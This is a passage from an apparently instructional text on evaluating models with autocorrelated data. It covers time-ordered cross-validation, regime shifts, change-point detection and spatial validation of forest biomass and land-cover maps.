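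In 1995, Peter Hall, Joel Horowitz and Bing-Yi Jing showed that the best block length for estimating a variance grows in proportion to the cube root of the series length, so a series eight times as long needs blocks twice as long. The constant of proportionality depends on the autocorrelation, which the analyst has to estimate, so trying several block lengths is sensible. If the standard error is still rising steeply at the longest usable length, the series is too short for a reliable answer.

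### Cross-validation in time order

Shuffled cross-validation has the same weakness with time series as with several records per patient. In a five-part shuffled split, 96% of held-out days have at least one neighbouring day in the training set. If the correlation between neighbouring days is ρ = 0.8, a model that recognises the neighbour and copies 0.8 of its deviation from the mean explains 64% of the variance, but it would not help predict next year.

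Blocked cross-validation holds out a continuous stretch of time and removes a gap on each side of it. Forward chaining goes further and trains only on data from before the test period. With 900 days and gaps of 20 days, a schedule could be:

| Training days | Gap | Test days |
|---|---|---|
| 1–300 | 301–320 | 321–500 |
| 1–500 | 501–520 | 521–700 |
| 1–700 | 701–720 | 721–900 |

A correlation of 0.8 between consecutive days falls to about 0.01 after 20 days. The gap between the training and test data must also be at least as long as the forecast horizon. If the model predicts total rainfall over the next seven days, the outcome for day 300 is not known until day 307, so a model trained on that outcome and tested from day 301 would use information from the future. A longer gap is appropriate if the model will run for months between refits.

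Blocked cross-validation uses more of the data, because each model can also train on days after its test block. Forward chaining is closer to real use, but its early models have less training data and may perform worse than the final one. Christoph Bergmeir, Rob Hyndman and Bonsoo Koo showed in 2018 that ordinary cross-validation, which shuffles the data, is valid for a model that predicts a series from its own past values if the model's errors are uncorrelated. Checking the residuals for autocorrelation is therefore a useful first step.

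### A change of regime

Mixing, blocking and the block bootstrap all assume that the series is stationary (its statistical behaviour stays the same over time). If the process changes, for example when a calm market enters a crisis, earlier blocks are still nearly independent of later ones but come from a different distribution. More data from before the change then narrows the error bars without improving the forecasts.

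Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, treats a series as a mixture of calm and crisis periods. If crises make up a share π of the training data and a share q of the future, then

future error − training-mixture error = (q − π) × (crisis error − calm error)

where each error is the model's expected error under those conditions. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of calm days and 30% of crisis days. If crises rise from 5% of days in training to 30% afterwards, its error rises by 0.25 × 0.20, or five percentage points, although nothing about the model has changed.

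Long regimes also leave few independent blocks, even when the switching between them is stationary. Suppose a crisis has a 1% chance of starting on any calm day and a 4% chance of ending on any crisis day, so calm periods average 100 days and crises 25. For 2,500 trading days, or about ten years, Poudel's version of the blocking argument requires blocks of 189 days, which leaves 13 blocks.

Poudel tested the formula on 25 years of global equity indices. A penalty calculated from the actual share of crisis days in the later period had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the gap between the models' errors in training and in later use. A penalty estimated from the training period alone had no significant correlation with that gap. The training data contained information about what crises look like but not about when the next one would come. Twenty-five years contain only a handful of major market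 crises, so the correlation of 0.73 is based on few independent events.

A replay buffer can also hold data from an old regime. Elsayed and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot on a floor that switched between high and low friction every two million steps. SAC, a standard method with a buffer of a million transitions, learned to walk on the first floor, but its performance collapsed at the first switch and stayed low. Old data may explain the initial collapse but not the whole failure, because a million steps after the switch the buffer contained only new data. A streaming method without a buffer recovered after every switch.

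### Rolling refits and change-point tests

A rolling refit estimates the model on a moving window, such as the latest 200 days, and plots each parameter over time. Suppose the true slope of a regression is 1.0 for 600 days and 0.4 for the next 300, with equally variable inputs. A single fit to all 900 days gives about 0.8, which describes neither period. The rolling estimate stays near 1.0 until the change, then falls to about 0.4 over the next 200 days. A shorter window would react sooner but give noisier estimates.

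Autocorrelation can look like a regime change. With ρ = 0.8, the averages of two adjacent 100-day windows typically differ by 0.41 standard deviations even if the process never changes. The formula for independent data gives 0.14, so it would make an ordinary difference of 0.4 look highly significant. Error bars around a rolling estimate should therefore come from a block bootstrap within each window, although a short window may contain too few blocks.

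Change-point tests look for the date of a change. One classic method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. To detect a rise in the mean, it updates a running total S with each new value x, measured in standard deviations from the old mean:

S = max(0, previous S + x − 0.5)

and raises an alarm when S passes a threshold, such as 5. While the mean is unchanged, S keeps falling back towards 0. If the mean rises by one standard deviation, S grows by about 0.5 a step and triggers an alarm after about ten steps. Running the test on a model's forecast errors shows when it has stopped fitting. If those errors are autocorrelated, long runs of high values cause false alarms, so the analyst should first model the dependence or set the threshold from a stable period of the same series.

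Outliers also cause false alarms, since a single value of 6 takes S from 0 to 5.5. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination*, studied tests that resist outliers. If a share ε of the observations is contaminated and the rest are known only to have bounded variance, no method can reliably detect a change much smaller than √ε standard deviations. For ε = 1%, this limit is on the order of 0.1 standard deviations. For changes between this limit and about one standard deviation, halving the size of the change roughly quadruples the shortest achievable detection delay. These results assume independent observations, so detection in an autocorrelated series is likely to take longer.

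## Neighbouring pixels in maps of African forest biomass

Places resemble their neighbours in every direction, much as consecutive days resemble each other. Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) predicted the biomass of central African forests from satellite and climate data in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*. Their model appeared to explain 53% of the variation when tested on a random split, but it explained almost none more than 100 km from the nearest training data. The result intensified a dispute about how to test maps, because a model's accuracy far from its training data and the average accuracy of a finished map are different quantities.

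### The forest data and two ways to split them

Aboveground biomass is the mass of living trees per hectare, and estimates of forest carbon depend on it. Two widely used maps of tropical biomass showed opposite regional patterns in central Africa, although the models behind them had good test scores. Ploton and colleagues suspected that the tests were misleading, so they reproduced the usual approach with unusually good field data: logging inventories from five countries, with 11.8 million measured trees in more than 190,000 plots. They averaged the plots within one-kilometre squares to make about 60,000 pixels, and kept the 28,225 that had dense, stable forest and at least three plots.

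They then fitted a random forest with 36 predictors. Nine came from MODIS, a satellite instrument that measures reflected light, and 27 described climate, terrain and soil.

| Test | R² | Typical error (tonnes per hectare) |
|---|---|---|
| Random tenfold cross-validation | 0.53 | 56.5 |
| Spatial cross-validation, 44 clusters | 0.14 | 77.5 |
| Predicting the training average everywhere | – | 82.0 |

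(R² here is the squared correlation between predicted and observed biomass.)

For the spatial test, the researchers grouped the pixels into 44 clusters, each at most 150 km across, and held out one cluster at a time. The model's squared error was then only 11% lower than the error from predicting the training average for every pixel. Even this split did not fully separate test pixels from training pixels, because a pixel at the edge of the held-out cluster can lie close to training pixels in the next cluster.

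### The variogram and the correlation range

A variogram shows how quickly places become different as the distance between them grows. For each distance h, the analyst takes all pairs of pixels about that far apart and calculates

γ(h) = ½ × average of (difference in biomass)²

If biomass has variance σ² and the correlation between pixels at distance h is ρ(h), the semivariance is σ² × (1 − ρ(h)). The curve therefore starts low and levels off at σ² once the pixels are uncorrelated, at a distance called the correlation range. With a standard deviation of 82 tonnes, uncorrelated pixels typically differ by 82 × √2 = 116 tonnes. Pairs that typically differ by half as much have a correlation of 0.75.

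In the African data, biomass was spatially correlated over distances of up to about 120 km, and the predictors over distances of up to roughly 250 to 500 km. The training set therefore contained many pixels that were correlated with any randomly chosen test pixel.

Often the correlation fades gradually with distance but never reaches zero, as in ρ(h) = e^(−h/r). Analysts then commonly report the practical range, the distance at which the correlation has fallen to 5%, which is about 3r for this formula.

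### Buffered leave-one-out cross-validation

A spatial split gives one score for a mixture of distances. Buffered leave-one-out cross-validation shows how the score changes with distance:

1. Hold out one pixel.
2. Remove all training pixels within a chosen radius of it.
3. Fit the model to the remaining pixels and predict the one held out.
4. Repeat for many pixels, then for other radii.

Ploton and colleagues used 16 buffer radii from 0 to 150 km. They tested 100 random pixels at each radius and repeated this ten times, which took 16,000 fits. R² was 0.50 without a buffer, about 0.15 with a 50 km buffer and practically zero beyond 100 km, where the model's typical error was the same as that from predicting the training average.

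A large buffer can also remove every training pixel with a climate similar to the test pixel's, which would make the test harder for a different reason. The researchers therefore replaced any test pixel whose predictor values fell outside the range of the remaining training data. Test pixels could still have new combinations of values within that range, but the replacement makes an unfamiliar climate less likely to explain the whole decline.

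### What the model had learned

Ploton and colleagues trained a second random forest to predict biomass from the pixels' geographic coordinates alone. It did about as well as the model with 36 predictors, and as the buffer grew, its accuracy fell in the same way. They also predicted the coordinates from the 36 predictors. A model trained on only 500 pixels had a typical error of about 25 km.

A pixel's combination of rainfall, temperature, terrain and reflected light almost identifies its location. Biomass stays correlated over much more than 25 km, so a flexible model can use that combination to reproduce the biomass of nearby training pixels. The EEG models identified patients in a similar way.

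The coordinates test alone would not prove that the predictors are uninformative, because real causes of biomass, such as rainfall, also vary with location. But a general relationship between rainfall and biomass should still improve predictions 100 km from the training data, and the buffered test found almost no improvement. The satellite data are also unlikely to help much, because the MODIS signal stops responding to biomass at around 100 tonnes per hectare and these forests average 296. Ploton and colleagues acknowledge that other uses of MODIS, such as tracking seasonal changes, might work better.

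The same comparison raised doubts about a published world map of soil nematodes (tiny worms). The map's model used 73 predictors and had an R² of 0.86 under random cross-validation, while a model with only coordinates reached 0.80.

### Why the residuals looked clean

Analysts often check a spatial model by plotting a variogram of its residuals. If the curve is flat, the errors have no remaining spatial pattern. The biomass model's variogram was flat, even for the held-out residuals from random cross-validation.

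Suppose biomass is the sum of a regional level shared by neighbouring pixels and local noise that is independent between pixels. A model that copies the regional level from nearby training pixels leaves only the local noise, so its residuals are uncorrelated. A model that predicts the regional level from its real causes leaves the same residuals. The residuals of both models therefore have the same variogram as long as the test pixels have training pixels nearby. If a buffer removes those neighbours, only the second model can still predict the regional level.

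### How many independent samples an image contains

Spatial correlation also makes error bars too narrow. Young (2026), in *How Many Independent Samples Does a Satellite Image Contain?*, studied classifiers that assign each pixel to a type of land cover. For an image of n by n pixels with correlation range r, also in pixels, the effective sample size is of order

n²/r²

The proof of the upper bound on the error extends the blocking argument for time series to two dimensions. It keeps a grid of single pixels with a gap of g pixels between them in both directions, which leaves about (n/g)² pixels. If dependence falls exponentially with distance, a gap of order r × log n, where r is the range, makes these pixels nearly independent. The bound depends on r² because the gaps reduce the number of both rows and columns. Larger blocks would average out some noise, but Young shows that they weaken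 the bound overall.

If r = 30 pixels, or 300 metres on the ground, an image of 10,000 by 10,000 pixels from the European satellite Sentinel-2 contains only about 10⁸/30² ≈ 111,000 independent samples. Error bars that treat all 100 million pixels as independent are therefore too narrow by a factor of 30.

This count is only a rough guide. If the constants in the proof were 1, the gap would be 30 × log(10,000) ≈ 276 pixels, and the guarantee would be based on about 1,300 pixels. For estimating an average when the correlation is e^(−h/r), the correlations around a pixel add up to about 2πr², which gives a count of 10⁸/(2π × 30²) ≈ 17,700 pixels. The count also depends on how the range is defined. Young's tests use r, but the advice to analysts is to use the practical range, which is three times as large and gives a ninth of the count.

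### The matching lower bound

Young constructs a difficult image to rule out that a weak proof made the upper bound on the error too pessimistic. That doubt remains about the slow rate for deep Q-learning. The image consists of square tiles r pixels wide, and all pixels in a tile have the same features and label. Each tile is drawn independently, and the grid starts at a random position so that no location is special. The n² pixels then contain only about (n/r)² different pieces of information, and no learning method can extract more. So no proof can establish a better rate for every image with range r, apart from logarithmic factors.

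The lower bound describes the worst case, because real pixels differ somewhat within a tile and those differences can add information about how features relate to labels. In Young's simulations, doubling r reduced the effective sample size by a factor of about 3.4, close to the predicted 4. On 43 real satellite tiles, test areas of 112,000 to 158,000 pixels had effective sample sizes between 91 and 11,915. These estimates came from a block bootstrap with blocks one range wide. They fell when the blocks were larger, so they may still be too high.

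If the range differs by direction, the product of the two ranges replaces r². In a radar image of Chesapeake Bay, the signal stayed correlated over 73 pixels from east to west but only 9 from north to south. If the range differs by land cover, the average of the squared ranges replaces r². For example, a scene that is half cropland, with a range of 40, and half forest, with a range of 5, gives n²/812. Squaring the average range instead would give n²/506, which is too optimistic.

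The formula does not apply directly to the biomass pixels because they do not fill a square. But with a range of 120 km, the 44 clusters better indicate how many independent regions the data cover than the 28,225 pixels do.

### The case for a probability sample

The title of Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, sums up the main objection to the biomass study's method. A map's accuracy is its average error over all its pixels, including those close to training data. A test that removes nearby training data measures the error only for predictions made far from training data, which are harder.

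They recommend a probability sample, in which every pixel has a known, positive chance of selection. In the simplest version, a computer picks locations at random, field teams measure them, and the analyst averages the squared errors. This method, called design-based validation, needs no correction for autocorrelation because the randomness comes from the choice of locations, not from the forest.

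For example, suppose a map is wrong by 20 tonnes everywhere in its northern half and by 60 tonnes everywhere in its southern half. The errors are perfectly correlated within each half, and the true mean squared error is (20² + 60²)/2 = 2,000. Random locations fall in each half equally often on average, so their mean squared error is an unbiased estimate of the true value. The squared errors have a standard deviation of 1,600, so with 100 random locations the estimate has a standard error of 1,600/√100 = 160, by the ordinary formula for independent data.

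This is consistent with Young's result, because an analyst who measured every pixel would know this map's accuracy exactly but would still have only about n²/r² independent samples for judging how well the model will do on another image from the same process.

Wadoux and colleagues tested their argument in a 928 by 1,642 km area of the Amazon. They treated an existing biomass map as the truth, so they could calculate any model's real error. They drew 500 training pixels, fitted a random forest with 28 predictors, and repeated this 500 times for each of three sampling designs. A separate probability sample of 500 pixels gave unbiased estimates of the error every time. Random cross-validation was nearly unbiased when the training pixels were evenly or randomly spread, but too optimistic when they were clustered. Both spatial cross-validation methods were too pessimistic under all three designs,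 and the buffered method was the worst.

The size of the buffer explains much of this. With 500 randomly placed pixels, an average location in that area is about 28 km from the nearest one. The buffer was 350 km, so the map was tested at more than ten times the distance at which it would normally be used.

The African inventories are clustered in logging concessions with large gaps between them. In the Amazon experiment, the clustered design also led random cross-validation to overestimate accuracy, which supports part of Ploton and colleagues' criticism.

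Cost is the main obstacle to probability samples. Some large projects do collect them, such as WorldCereal, a global crop-mapping system whose cropland map was checked against one (Sialelli, Young and colleagues, 2026, *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO products*). But Meyer and Pebesma (2022), in *Machine learning-based global maps of ecological variables*, find it hard to imagine a random sample of the whole world for anything that requires digging up soil or counting worms.

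### Matching the test distances to the map

Meyer and Pebesma accommodate both sides by applying the rule for medical splits to maps: cross-validation should create prediction tasks like those the model faces when it fills in the map. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, call for a class of methods that do this. One of them, nearest-neighbour distance matching, works as follows:

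1. For every location on the map, measure the distance to the nearest training point.
2. Divide the training points into folds, and measure the distance from each held-out point to the nearest point in the other folds.
3. Choose the folds for which the two sets of distances are most alike.

If the training points are randomly spread, this gives nearly random folds. If they are clustered, it keeps larger groups together.

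The error of a biomass map depends on how far its pixels are from inventory plots. Suppose half of a map lies next to plots, where the typical error is 56.5 tonnes, and half lies more than 100 km away, where it is 82 tonnes. The error over the whole map is then √((56.5² + 82²)/2) = 70 tonnes. Random cross-validation would underestimate it at 56.5 tonnes, and cross-validation with a wide buffer would overestimate it at 82 tonnes.

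Linnenbrink and colleagues repeated the Amazon experiment with extra sampling designs. Distance matching gave reliable estimates when the training points were random, unevenly spread or clustered. Its estimates were too optimistic when the model had to predict an entirely separate region, because matching the distances could not reproduce the unfamiliar conditions there.

### Conditions that distance does not capture

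Training points can be unrepresentative in ways other than distance. In *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, Brenning and Suesse (2026) found in simulations that distance matching removed the bias for clustered samples, but not for samples that favoured one kind of environment. They propose weighting the held-out errors so that the tests match the map in both distance and environment.

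Their example is nitrogen dioxide in Germany, where half of the 503 monitoring stations are in the most densely populated 2% of the country. Pollution is harder to predict in cities, where the variance of the errors is about three times as high. If rural variance is 1, an unweighted test that is half urban gives an average of 2. A map that is 2% urban has an average of 0.02 × 3 + 0.98 × 1 = 1.04, so its typical error is 28% lower. The actual weighted estimates were typically 15% to 35% lower than the others. Ordinary cross-validation probably overestimated the error here, although the true error is unknown. The weighted result also had an effective sample size of only 63, because a few rural stations had to represent most of the country.

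In *Crop Mapping Evaluation under Sampling Bias*, Zaytar, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) knew the true crop on each parcel, because European farmers declare it to claim subsidies. They imitated common habits of field teams, such as favouring large parcels or working in one pilot area. They scored the maps by macro-F1, which gives each class equal weight and has a maximum of 1. Under the most harmful habit in each of five regions, holding out blocks of 5 km still overstated the score by up to 0.18. Distance matching removed at most a quarter of the three largest errors. Giving more weight to labels from under-represented conditions reduced the largest error to 0.07.

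For a Kenyan dataset of photographs taken from the roadside, the score was 0.93 with random folds, 0.76 with blocks and 0.61 with weights. The last score has a wide 95% interval, 0.34 to 0.82, because the 2,478 labels had an effective sample size of only about 20 after weighting.

### Accuracy over this map or in an unsampled region

The choice of test depends on the question and on how the data were collected.

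| Question | Data | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| How accurate is this map on average? | A separate probability sample | Average error at the sampled locations |
| How accurate is this map on average? | Training points spread evenly or at random | Random cross-validation |
| How accurate is this map on average? | Clustered or selective training points | Distance-matched folds, with weights for under-represented conditions |
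| How well will the model predict an unsampled region? | Training points from several regions | Holding out whole regions, at distances like those to the new region |

The near-zero R² beyond 100 km is good evidence that the 36 predictors had no relationship with biomass that the model could apply in a new region. It does not measure the map's average accuracy, because the map also includes pixels beside the inventories. The R² of 0.53 describes only places as close to inventory data as the test pixels were. The spatial score of 0.14 would describe the whole map only if distances to the training data in that test matched those across the map.

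Holding out regions cannot answer the last question if the new region differs from all of them. Meyer and Pebesma point out that data from a few clusters include some points that are far apart but little independent information about what changes over those distances. They recommend greying out the parts of a map where the predictors differ too much from the training data. In the repeated Amazon experiment, cross-validation scores came closer to the true error within the remaining area. However, if the biomass of a new forest differs because of something the model does not include, such as past logging, its predictors can still resemble the training data, and wrong predictions can stay on the map.
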